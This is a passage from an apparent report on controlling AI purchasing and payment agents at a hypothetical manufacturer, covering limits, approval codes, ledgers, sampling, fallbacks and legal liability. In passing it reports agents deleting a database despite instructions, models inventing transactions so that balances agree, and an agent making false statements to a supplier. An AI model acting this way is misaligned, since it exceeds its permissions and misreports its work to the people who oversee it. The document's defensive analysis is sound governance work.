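The purchasing agent might spend more than $5,000 on an order even if the firm told it never to, just as Replit's agent deleted the database despite clear instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026 and updated in May, advises firms to use access controls that stop an agent from calling a forbidden tool. At the pump manufacturer, the ERP system would reject any order above $5,000, and the agent's login would give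 it no access to that setting.

A limit per order doesn't restrict total spending. If the agent malfunctioned like Knight Capital's router and ordered $4,500 of seals every two seconds, it would commit the firm to about $6 million in 45 minutes without breaking the limit. So the firm also needs to limit the number of orders per hour and the amount spent per day.

The limit on total daily payments is hard to set. Suppose the firm pays its suppliers $600,000 on an average day and $900,000 on its busiest. A limit below $900,000 would block legitimate payments, but a limit of $900,000 would let an error on an average day waste $300,000. Limits for each supplier can be much tighter. If the firm never needs more than $6,000 of seals in a week, a weekly limit of $6,000 would have blocked the second of the two orders that followed the distributor's question.

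Somebody then has to maintain limits for hundreds of suppliers. In a busy season, blocked orders pile up in the purchasing manager's queue, and the easiest remedy is to raise the limits. The limits also don't block small errors, however long they continue.

The firm should also check that its limits work. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment. If the limit is $5,000, placing a test order for $5,001 takes a minute. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that couldn't block orders, and a similar test would have revealed the flaw.

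### Approval for one exact payment

Suppose the controller approves $4,500 for the seal supplier. An hour later the payment agent reads a fraudster's email claiming that the supplier has a new bank account, updates the record and sends the money there. The log still shows a valid approval. PYMNTS argues that human approval is useless if the agent controls what happens afterwards, and reports that finance chiefs are starting to tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account.

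To do this, software outside the agent can compute a short code from these details and the invoice number. The controller approves that code on her own device. Just before the money leaves, the bank or a separate payment program computes the code again. If even one digit of the account number has changed, the codes differ and the payment stops. Each approval should expire and work only once, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice. European banking rules have required a similar link between approval, amount and payee for most online payments since 2019.

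The drawback is that legitimate corrections also cancel the approval. If the supplier takes $90 off the invoice for a damaged seal, the controller has to approve the payment again.

This control doesn't help if the details were already wrong. If the purchasing agent's new supplier in March had been fake, the controller would have approved the fraudster's account number, and the codes would have matched. She also needs to see the same data that the code covers. If she reads a summary written by the agent instead, she may authorize something other than what she thinks she is approving.

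### Separate agents and credentials

PYMNTS describes the safest finance agent as one that can't finish the job alone. At the pump manufacturer, the purchasing agent could propose a new supplier, but a person would have to add it to the approved list. The matching agent could read purchase orders and delivery notes but not edit them. The payment agent could pay only invoices that the matching agent had cleared. Someone who took over the purchasing agent could then place a false order but couldn't pay for it.

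Each agent needs its own login. IMDA recommends tying every agent's identity to a responsible person or department, and keeping its permissions narrow, temporary and non-transferable. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so a buyer with a $5,000 spending limit couldn't set up an agent with an $8,000 limit.

The extra logins cost little, but managing them takes work. Someone has to delete the logins of agents the firm no longer uses. When an agent lacks a permission, its job stops until somebody grants it, and a busy administrator may grant far more access than the job needs.

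Separate logins also achieve little if the orchestrator holds all of them, or if the payment agent treats every message from the purchasing agent as an instruction. Agents running on the same model may also miss the same problems. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with agents that act for several people or create other agents. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, takes a blunter approach and by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's products, so they can't act across the rest of MSD's systems.

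### A ledger the agents can't write to

In Penrose's accounting test, some models invented transactions to make a balance agree. An independent ledger would expose this. It is a second record of the firm's transactions, built from sources outside the ERP system, such as bank data, warehouse counts and supplier statements. If an agent invents a $4,500 payment, the bank has no record of it, and the controller sees the difference the next morning.

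Each ledger entry can also include a code computed from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes after it and exposes the change. If the firm recorded changes to its settings this way, the auditor in January could see what the spending limit was in March and who had set it. However, the auditor couldn't tell from the codes whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

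Comparing two records produces false alarms. A payment sent on Friday evening may not appear at the bank until Monday. If 2 percent of the firm's 400 daily payments differ for such harmless reasons, staff have eight to look into, which takes about an hour. The bigger danger is that someone will fill the ledger from the ERP system to save money. If the system records 50 seals when 45 arrived, the ledger will also show 50, and the comparison will miss the error.

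### Delays and cancellation rights

Suppliers often allow 30 days for payment, so holding the $4,500 payment for two days does the pump manufacturer almost no harm. Holding a purchase order for a day may delay the pump by a day. That is tolerable when the pump takes three weeks to build, but not when a customer urgently needs a spare part. The firm will have to allow exceptions for urgent orders, even though fraudsters often claim that their requests are urgent.

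At 400 payments a day, a two-day hold keeps 800 payments waiting. The hold prevents losses only if the firm uses that time to check the payments, for instance by comparing them with the independent ledger or calling suppliers whose bank details have changed.

IMDA points out that an action is hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. The firm can sometimes negotiate the right to cancel an order with the seal supplier within 24 hours. It could also buy ten seals now and 40 later. If the forecast proves wrong before the second order, the firm has spent $900 on seals it doesn't need instead of $4,500. However, it may pay more per seal, and for a second delivery.

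### Checking a few transactions properly

The three finance staff can carefully check only 180 of the day's 2,000 transactions. If 40 transactions are above $20,000, the staff could check all 40 and pick the other 140 at random from the remaining 1,960.

The random sample shows how often the system makes mistakes overall, which a review of only the large transactions can't, and nobody can predict which transactions it will include. But it covers only one routine transaction in 14, so about 93 percent of routine errors get through, and the firm has to be able to afford the losses.

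A reviewer may also miss an error in a transaction she does check. The firm can measure how often this happens by planting known errors and removing them before any money moves. If she finds 70 of 100, her true detection rate for such errors is probably between 60 and 80 percent. Her rate may be lower for kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, uses sample checks in its own IT department. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, an agent handles 60 percent of staff requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of its decisions biweekly. Dayos doesn't say how many errors the audits found. A wrong password reset is also much easier to undo than a wrong payment.

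### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor may replace the model behind the purchasing agent after the firm has spent months learning how far to trust it. The firm can have the agent's authorization lapse when the model changes, until a named person renews it. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, the team that builds a report-writing tool also monitors it for model changes and manages the updates, so users don't have to.

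Testing the new model from scratch would take the finance staff 17 working days. A quicker test is to run the old and new models on a copy of last week's 10,000 transactions and read only the cases where they differ. If the models differ on 1 percent, the staff would have 100 cases to read, which would take them about 13 hours in total. In the meantime, the firm could lower the agent's limit to $1,000.

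This test compares the new model with the old one, so it can't reveal mistakes that both make. It also requires access to the old model, which the vendor may already have withdrawn. If the new version fixes a security problem, delaying the update leaves the company exposed to it, and a customer that uses the vendor's hosted software may not be able to delay the update at all.

### Approving each act or writing the policy

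A firm with all these controls still has to decide how much people should approve. In its January version, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and lists payments as irreversible, but it also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale". Careful approval of 400 payments a day would take the pump manufacturer 53 hours of staff time, and it has only 24 hours available each day. It would be more realistic to require approval only for payments above a set amount, which IMDA also gives as an example.

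Auditoria.AI, which sells AI agents to finance departments, wants to remove people from routine approvals. Under what it calls "Governed Autonomy", a firm's staff write policies on what agents may do and when, software applies them to every transaction, and people handle the exceptions. Rohit Gupta, its chief executive, argues that if every invoice still needs a person, the bottleneck just moves from doing the work to approving it. Auditoria has an obvious interest in this view, but Amdahl's law supports the point about the bottleneck. *When AI Starts Acting*, a critique of the Singapore framework by the consultancy Code Partners, warns that requiring a signature for each of a thousand agents' small tasks would wipe out the financial return, so firms would come under immense pressure to drop the signatures.

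The main objection to relying on policies is that they cover only the situations their writers imagined. Those writers probably didn't foresee the distributor's price inquiry, but a person approving the orders for seals would have seen nothing unusual either. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many serious errors look unusual enough for a rule to flag.

Suppose the system makes two errors a day, and the firm's rules flag 60 of the 2,000 transactions, including one of the errors. The staff check those 60 carefully, then spend the rest of their time checking 120 of the others at random. If they notice every error in the transactions they check, they find about 1.06 errors a day. Glancing at all 2,000 would find 0.27 a day if staff caught errors at the rate Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. If the rules are useless and flag transactions no more likely to be wrong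 than the rest, the staff find 0.18 a day, the same as with purely random checks. So the policy approach finds many more errors than glancing at everything if the rules are good, and somewhat fewer if they are useless. A firm can find out how good its rules are by comparing error rates in the flagged and random groups.

Individual approval still makes sense for a small number of acts, especially those that change the rules. Dayos sorts its IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent may not touch security changes or permissions at all. The pump manufacturer could sort its own decisions in a similar way:

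| Act | Can the firm undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Move a pump to another slot on the line | Yes, until work starts | The scheduling agent |
| Order standard seals for $1,800 | Yes, within the supplier's cancellation period | The purchasing agent, within its limits |
| Pay a known supplier $4,500 | Only if the supplier agrees | The payment agent, after a two-day hold |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone to the wrong account | A person, after calling the supplier |
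| Raise a spending limit | Yes, but not the orders already placed under it | Two people |

If the firm adopts this table, the controller no longer approves most payments, but she still controls where money can go and how much can be sent. She may also think harder about a few broad decisions than about many small ones, as Claude Code's users seem to do with plans.

### Public guidance

Singapore's digital ministry launched its framework for agentic AI in Davos on January 22 and called it the world's first comprehensive guide for firms deploying agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The May update added real cases and advice on systems with several agents, agents from outside vendors, and automation bias (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

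IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short and clear, train reviewers to recognise common failures, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. A short request is easier for a tired reviewer to handle, but it may leave out the forecast behind an order. IMDA also suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it acts, so the purchasing manager could correct the number of pumps before any orders for seals go out.

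The framework is weaker on interactions between agents from different firms. Code Partners asks what happens when a firm's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and complains that the framework treats agents as if each stayed within its own boundaries. In its update, IMDA concedes that such interactions are harder to test, especially when a firm can't inspect the other side's system.

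In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers how agents work together and identify themselves, and how to secure them, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has also released a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents, the same problem that the separate logins address. NIST invited financial, health care and education organisations to listening sessions and will use the results to inform later standards and possible guidance. NIST was still gathering views at that stage, while Singapore had already published detailed advice.

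### What the largest companies disclose

Outsiders cannot easily see which of these controls companies use. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies say publicly about the risks of AI. It checks 539 documents from 200 companies against a list of 24 risks. The sample consists of the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

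Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk, most often discrimination. Only four acknowledged the loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI systems, and one acknowledged the risks of several agents interacting. All of these companies were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Companies in the group that includes most heavy manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 risks each.

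The other 96 companies may be addressing the problem without publishing anything about it, and a company that publishes a good statement may still do little. A manufacturer might also treat a wrong payment by an agent as an ordinary internal control matter rather than an AI risk.

The study contains even less about what companies do in response. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to link the action to a risk. A supplier or investor reading these documents usually couldn't tell whether a company limits its AI agents' spending or who may change the limit. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

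### Keeping the ability to work without the system

When a control finds a serious fault, the firm may have to switch off its agents. IMDA advises firms to consider fallback solutions for such cases. Staff can look up stock and enter orders themselves if the ERP system still works, but if a cyberattack takes it down too, they need another source even for suppliers' phone numbers.

The pump manufacturer doesn't need enough staff to process all 400 daily orders by hand. Suppose its remaining staff can process 100 a day. After a five-day outage, 1,500 orders are waiting. If staff approvals limit the restarted system to 500 orders a day, clearing the backlog takes another 15 working days. The firm should therefore decide in advance which 100 orders go first. A spare part for a leaking acid pump is more urgent than a routine order for stock.

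Each of the six steps needs at least one person who can do it by hand, and a deputy, and these people need practice. IMDA warns that agents take over the entry-level tasks that new staff used to learn from. It recommends that firms identify the core skills of each job and give people enough work to maintain those skills. A payables clerk who matches invoices by hand one day a month spends about 5 percent of her working time on it.

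The firm also needs a nightly copy of its open orders, stock, prices, parts lists and suppliers' bank details, in files that staff can open without the ERP system. It should keep the copy where neither the agents nor an attacker on the firm's network can change it.

Some preparations depend on other companies:

- The software vendor should agree to give notice of model changes and to return the firm's data in a usable form.
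- The bank needs a procedure for urgent payments without the usual software, with the names of those who may approve them.
- Important suppliers should agree to take orders by phone from named employees.
- Customers' contracts should say what happens to delivery dates during an outage.

A good first test is for staff to process 40 orders by hand while the system handles the other 360. This shows how long each step takes and what the staff have forgotten, without delaying many customers. Later the firm can switch off all the agents for a day, and finally have a team work from the nightly copy with no access to the ERP system. The firm should count the orders shipped and the mistakes in them. It should also test restarting the system, which may order seals that a buyer has already ordered by phone.

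### Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks

In late August 2025, hackers attacked the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose group of hackers. The stoppage that followed shows what can happen when a manufacturer loses the systems that connect its operations, although AI did not cause it.

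JLR shut down its internal IT systems and suspended production at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. The halt began on September 1 and lasted about five weeks. JLR's British factories normally build around 1,000 cars a day, according to Hallam (2025) in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, so at five working days a week the halt would have meant roughly 25,000 fewer cars.

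The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the total cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. BusinessCloud reports that most of this came from lost manufacturing output. According to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), these are modelled figures from October 2025, when the Centre didn't expect a full recovery until January.

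Stopping the systems was far quicker than restarting them. On September 23, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the production pause to October 1 while the company planned the timing of a phased restart. Six days later, JLR said some sections of manufacturing would resume "in the coming days". A manager who expects a restart to take weeks will hesitate to switch off a faulty system, even if she has the authority to do it.

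The stoppage also affected more than 5,000 other organisations. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reports that the stoppage threatened to bankrupt businesses in JLR's supply chain. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Like those suppliers, a medium-sized firm such as the pump manufacturer could easily find that its own systems work but its largest customer can't take deliveries. Its fallback should include enough cash to survive a few weeks without that customer.

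A faulty purchasing agent would normally do less damage than this, since the firm could switch it off and keep the ERP system running. The cost would be closer to JLR's if nobody left at the firm could do the agent's work, or if the agent had corrupted the shared data and staff no longer knew which records to trust.

### Which controls have measured results

Some direct evidence supports enforcing rules outside the model. In BizAgentBench, the software blocked an agent's attempts to act before it had approval. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, which supports automated screening more generally. However, that check uses judgment, unlike a spending limit, which applies a fixed rule. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and on computer commands rather than payments.

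Merchants at a spare parts chain made it more profitable by correcting its software's forecasts. This suggests that it is better to have the planner read the distributor's inquiry than to have the purchasing manager approve more orders, although the merchants were correcting ordinary inventory software, not an integrated AI system.

The mathematics of sampling is solid, but how well random checks work also depends on how often reviewers notice an error. That rate varies a great deal between tasks, so a firm has to measure it for its own staff. The case for tying approval to an exact payment rests on logic. If the code and the final comparison are both outside the agent's reach, it is hard to see how it could change the account unnoticed. How much money this saves depends on how often the details change after approval rather than before.

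Accountants have long separated duties, compared their books with the bank's records and held payments for a weekly run. The case for applying these practices to AI agents rests mainly on analogy, which is weakest when separate agents run on the same model. The case for renewing approval after a model update also rests on reasoning, namely that earlier tests covered a different model.

JLR's losses show how expensive an outage can be, but not how much a better fallback would have saved. The pump manufacturer can roughly estimate this for itself by processing those 40 orders by hand and counting how many it finishes by the end of the day.

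## Who is legally responsible for the system's decisions

Even a firm with good controls will let some bad decisions through, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose the pump manufacturer is a publicly traded Delaware company, and its system makes two serious mistakes in one year.

First, the purchasing agent reads reports of a coming shortage of pump castings. It messages a supplier's sales agent and agrees to buy 100,000 castings a year for three years at $300 each, a total of $90 million. The ERP system blocks purchase orders above $5,000, but nobody has thought to limit agreements made by message. The shortage never comes and the price settles at $200, so the firm has agreed to pay $30 million more than the market price.

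Then the billing agent starts counting pumps as sold when customers order them rather than when they ship. A pump takes three weeks to build, so the year's recorded sales include 6,000 pumps that are still in the factory at the end of the year. The pumps sell for $2,500 each, so the accounts overstate revenue by $15 million.

### Whether the contract binds the firm

Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. The law generally treats what it does as the act of whoever uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So a company can't get out of a contract its AI system made by showing that none of its staff had read it.

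The firm could argue that the agent had no authority to spend $90 million. But when a human buyer exceeds a private spending limit, the deal usually still binds his employer if the employer led the supplier to believe he had authority. The casting supplier couldn't see the agent's $5,000 limit, and if the agent had been sending it valid orders for months, the firm would probably lose this argument.

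A company could also argue that the contract was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is one of the few appeal court decisions on mistakes in contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software left very few offers on the exchange. Quoine's platform then automatically closed out some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2. The price was about 250 times the market rate, according to the legal digest Summaria Iuridica. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

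A contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But nobody on either side was thinking about the price when these programs traded, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. According to a summary by the law firm WongPartnership, *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The court found that he hadn't. B2C2 won, despite what RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) calls a "catastrophic error in logic" in Quoine's software.

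One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. The Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have let a court set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Neither test would help the pump manufacturer. Paying $300 for a $200 casting looks like a bad bargain, and that alone doesn't let a firm out of a contract. If the agent had agreed to $20,000 per casting, Mance's test would probably release the firm. Under the majority's test, the outcome would depend on what the people behind the supplier's sales agent knew.

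That second question is hard to answer for AI agents. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) points out that the case concerned deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A programmer who writes such an algorithm has in a sense made its decisions in advance, so it is reasonable to ask what he knew. But nobody at the supplier decided in advance how a language model would respond to an absurd offer. The sales agent's log might contain a note that the buyer had misplaced a decimal point. It is unsettled whether a court would treat that note as the supplier's knowledge, and a Singapore judgment would not bind an American court.

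### False statements by an agent

An agent can also cost the firm money by giving someone wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and the airline refused the refund. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him $650.88 in damages in 2024.

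Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision a milestone but also an incremental development, because earlier cases had already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

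Moffatt won his negligence claim because the airline owed him a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. If the pump manufacturer's agent told a chemical plant that a seal would resist acid for ten years, the manufacturer couldn't blame the agent. The manufacturer might still defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent's answers carefully, unless it had promised the ten years in the contract.

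Suppliers could bring similar legal claims over false statements by AI purchasing agents. A supplier that gave a discount because an agent falsely said it was a loyal customer, as in Andon Labs' simulation, could sue the agent's owner for misrepresentation. A court would have to decide whether a firm can deceive someone when no person at the firm knew the statement was false.

### Who ends up paying

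If the pump manufacturer refuses to take the castings, the supplier can sell them elsewhere at $200 and claim the difference, which is again about $30 million. The manufacturer will want the software vendor to pay, but business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at around a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $500,000 a year for its agents, it could recover less than 2 percent of the loss under such a cap.

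The Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller argue in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) that the company using an algorithm should generally bear the loss. They reason that the company chooses how to specify and deploy the algorithm and benefits from it, so it can probably prevent failures at the lowest cost. Their argument is convincing for the castings deal, which a limit on agreements made by message would have stopped. It is less convincing if the vendor replaced the model overnight and the new one misread the shortage reports, because a three-person finance department can't prevent that as cheaply as the vendor could.

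### What the directors owe

The shareholders might also want the directors to pay. Delaware law places a company's business under the direction of its board, whose members must be natural persons. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced it had appointed an algorithm named Vital to its board, but Armour and Eidenmüller point out that Vital was legally only an observer.

A board can delegate nearly all operating decisions to managers, who can delegate them to software. It keeps a duty of oversight, which the Delaware courts have developed in several cases:

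- *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that paid about $250 million after staff made illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that a board must make sure the company has information and reporting systems that bring it timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance.
- *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) set a high bar for liability. Directors must have utterly failed to set up such a system, or have had one and consciously ignored it.
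- *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from contaminated ice cream that killed three people. The board had no process of its own for monitoring food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead.
- In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a duty of oversight too, within their own areas.

The castings contract probably wouldn't make the directors liable. Delaware judges rarely hold directors responsible for business losses they failed to foresee, and a bad purchase is a business loss. The false revenue puts them at greater risk because the law requires accurate accounts. If the board had received a report in September that 3 percent of sampled invoices were for pumps that hadn't shipped, and had done nothing, shareholders could argue that it knowingly ignored a warning. If there was no such report because nobody sampled invoices,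 they could argue that the board had no reporting system at all.

A claim against directors would still be hard to win. Directors only have to act in good faith, and a board that receives a short quarterly report on its AI agents will usually satisfy that duty. Armour and Eidenmüller think such a weak duty gives directors little reason to take compliance seriously. They also argue that directors can oversee AI properly only if they understand the main issues, such as where the data comes from and what goal the system pursues. Few boards were organised for this when Armour and Eidenmüller wrote. In 2013 only 3 percent of US public companies had a technology committee, and in 2017 less than 7 percent had a compliance committee.

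The law professor Michael Siebecker raises a deeper objection in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*. He argues that directors' duties assume transparency and human deliberation, and that if nobody can tell why a system made a decision, nobody can judge whether the directors acted responsibly. This overstates the problem for the duty of oversight. A court doesn't need to know why the billing agent changed its method to find out whether the board received reports and acted on them. But the objection has more force if the directors themselves approved the castings contract based on a recommendation whose reasoning they couldn't understand.

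Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts. An AI agent is not an officer, employee or expert, though its ledger entries may count as company records. Directors would be safer relying on a report from a named employee who has checked the agent's work.

### Who signs the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a public company's chief executive and finance chief personally responsible for its accounts. Under section 302, each must certify that they have reviewed the company's financial report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them, and they can't assign this responsibility to software.

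Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful. At the pump manufacturer, the finance chief presumably believed the revenue figure. Unless prosecutors could show that she had deliberately avoided finding out, she would have committed no crime, and neither would anyone else at the firm. Because the offense requires knowledge, fewer people can be guilty of it when fewer understand what the system does.

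The SEC can penalize a company for keeping inaccurate books or inadequate controls without proving intent. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have also required listed companies to take back bonuses that executives earned on misstated figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. If a finance chief received an extra $80,000 because revenue was overstated by $15 million, she has to repay it.

Her certification of the controls may matter more than her certification of the figures. If she certified that she had evaluated the billing control, but nobody had tested the agent since its last update, she can't blame the software for that. The controller below her signs no certification but may still lose her job because her name is on the approvals.

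### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted uses on high-risk systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products and the uses listed in its Annex III. The parts of that list most relevant inside an ordinary firm cover software that recruits people, makes decisions about their working conditions or promotion, allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors their performance. The list also covers credit assessments of individuals and safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

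The list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying castings, forecasting demand, invoicing a chemical plant or recording revenue, so the high-risk rules wouldn't cover either of the system's expensive mistakes.

Small changes in what an agent does can bring it under them, though:

- A scheduling agent that assigns pumps to production lines is outside the list. If it starts assigning workers to shifts according to how fast each one has worked, it is high-risk.
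- A billing agent may check whether a chemical company can pay. If it scores a self-employed plumber who wants to buy on credit, it is probably assessing an individual's creditworthiness.
- An agent that compares suppliers' prices is outside the list, but one that tracks how individual contractors perform on site may not be.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures suited to its risks and autonomy. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If the firm has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk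 system at work.

Firms must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That might not be enough for a financial audit. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the new seal supplier's payment from March would need a ten-month-old log.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the requirements had been due to apply.

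### One purchase and five legal positions

The Act's duties depend on what each function is for, so one purchase can fall under several rules. Samsami gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor repairing a highway bridge buys a single AI platform with five agents.

| Agent on the bridge project | Legal position | Nearest case at the pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Checks work against specifications | Transparency duties only | An assistant that answers staff questions about parts |
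| Assesses the condition of the bridge | Outside the high-risk list, but US rules require a qualified person to take part | The design agent that changes a seal |
| Allocates workers and scores subcontractors | High-risk, with no exemption | A scheduling agent that ranks workers by speed |
| Monitors site safety | High-risk, and possibly prohibited where it infers fatigue | A camera system that watches for tired operators |
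| Forecasts schedule and cost | No duty under any law reviewed | The demand and purchasing agents |

The Act's exemptions don't cover the third agent because it profiles individuals. The fourth agent raises a more urgent problem because, since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. There is an exception for medical or safety reasons, but Samsami considers it unresolved whether this covers detecting fatigue.

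A contractor who classified the whole platform once would get most of it wrong. Samsami recommends that firms classify each function separately, record the date and a responsible person, and make someone responsible for the connections between agents. Having someone in charge of those connections would have helped when one agent made an error in handling the distributor's question about 100 pumps and another agent made a purchase as a result.

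The platform is imaginary, and these are one engineer's readings of the law, so a regulator might disagree about individual agents. But the forecasting agent's result fits the wording of the Act well. The Act's infrastructure category covers the operation of roads and utilities, so software that judges whether a bridge is sound falls outside it. This shows that the Act doesn't rank uses only by how much physical harm they could do.

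American bridge inspection rules don't mention AI, but they require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and actively participate in the inspection. A model law for engineers similarly requires whoever is in charge of the work to be able to answer questions about the decisions made, which comes close to requiring that they understand those decisions. An engineer who had only clicked to approve the design agent's new seal would not meet that requirement. However, many American states exempt manufacturers' own engineers from licensing.

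### What financial supervisors expect

Banks and brokers have faced more specific demands. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who hadn't built a model validate it, and keep monitoring it in use. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. They wrote that this depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

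The pump manufacturer's controller has influence, since she can refuse any payment. She may lack the competence to question a demand forecast, and with 2,000 transactions in her queue, she has little incentive to try. Supervisors would expect a bank to give this job to someone else who has time for it. But they wrote their guidance for statistical models that produce estimates, and an agent that sends payments also needs controls on its actions.

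The SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to stock markets to have controls that block orders above preset credit limits before they reach the exchange. The chief executive must certify those controls every year. Knight Capital, which lacked such a block, paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

Neither set of requirements applies to a pump manufacturer. American bank regulators also said in 2023 that handing an activity to an outside company doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility for it. A manufacturer could adopt the same principle when dealing with an AI vendor, but no regulator would check whether it complied.

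### Companies with no people in charge

So far, there has been a person or a solvent company behind the software to hold responsible. Armour and Eidenmüller consider what happens when there is neither. They expect firms to try full automation first in what they call self-driving subsidiaries, small companies with one narrow function, such as holding a bundle of loans or running a single driverless taxi.

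Suppose the pump manufacturer moves its purchasing agent into a subsidiary with $1 million of capital, and the subsidiary signs the castings contract. The supplier has a claim for $30 million against a company that can pay $1 million. Limited liability normally protects the parent from having to pay the rest, and if the subsidiary has no human directors, the supplier has no director to sue either.

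A supplier can protect itself by demanding a guarantee from the parent company before it signs a contract with an undercapitalised subsidiary. People who never agreed to deal with the subsidiary don't have that chance, such as a chemical plant worker injured by leaking acid because the subsidiary's AI design agent picked the wrong seal.

Armour and Eidenmüller propose that companies without human directors declare a permitted goal when they register. These companies would be strictly liable for unlawful harm their algorithms cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. They would also have to carry liability insurance, with safer companies paying lower premiums. Armour and Eidenmüller concede that strict liability discourages innovation. Insurers would also need loss records to set premiums, but few exist for AI agents, and a premium based on last year's model may be badly wrong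 for this year's.

Their alternative is to make shareholders pay for such harm in proportion to their holdings. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary would then pay everything, which removes the advantage of setting up the subsidiary. Making shareholders pay gets harder when there are many of them, because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies.

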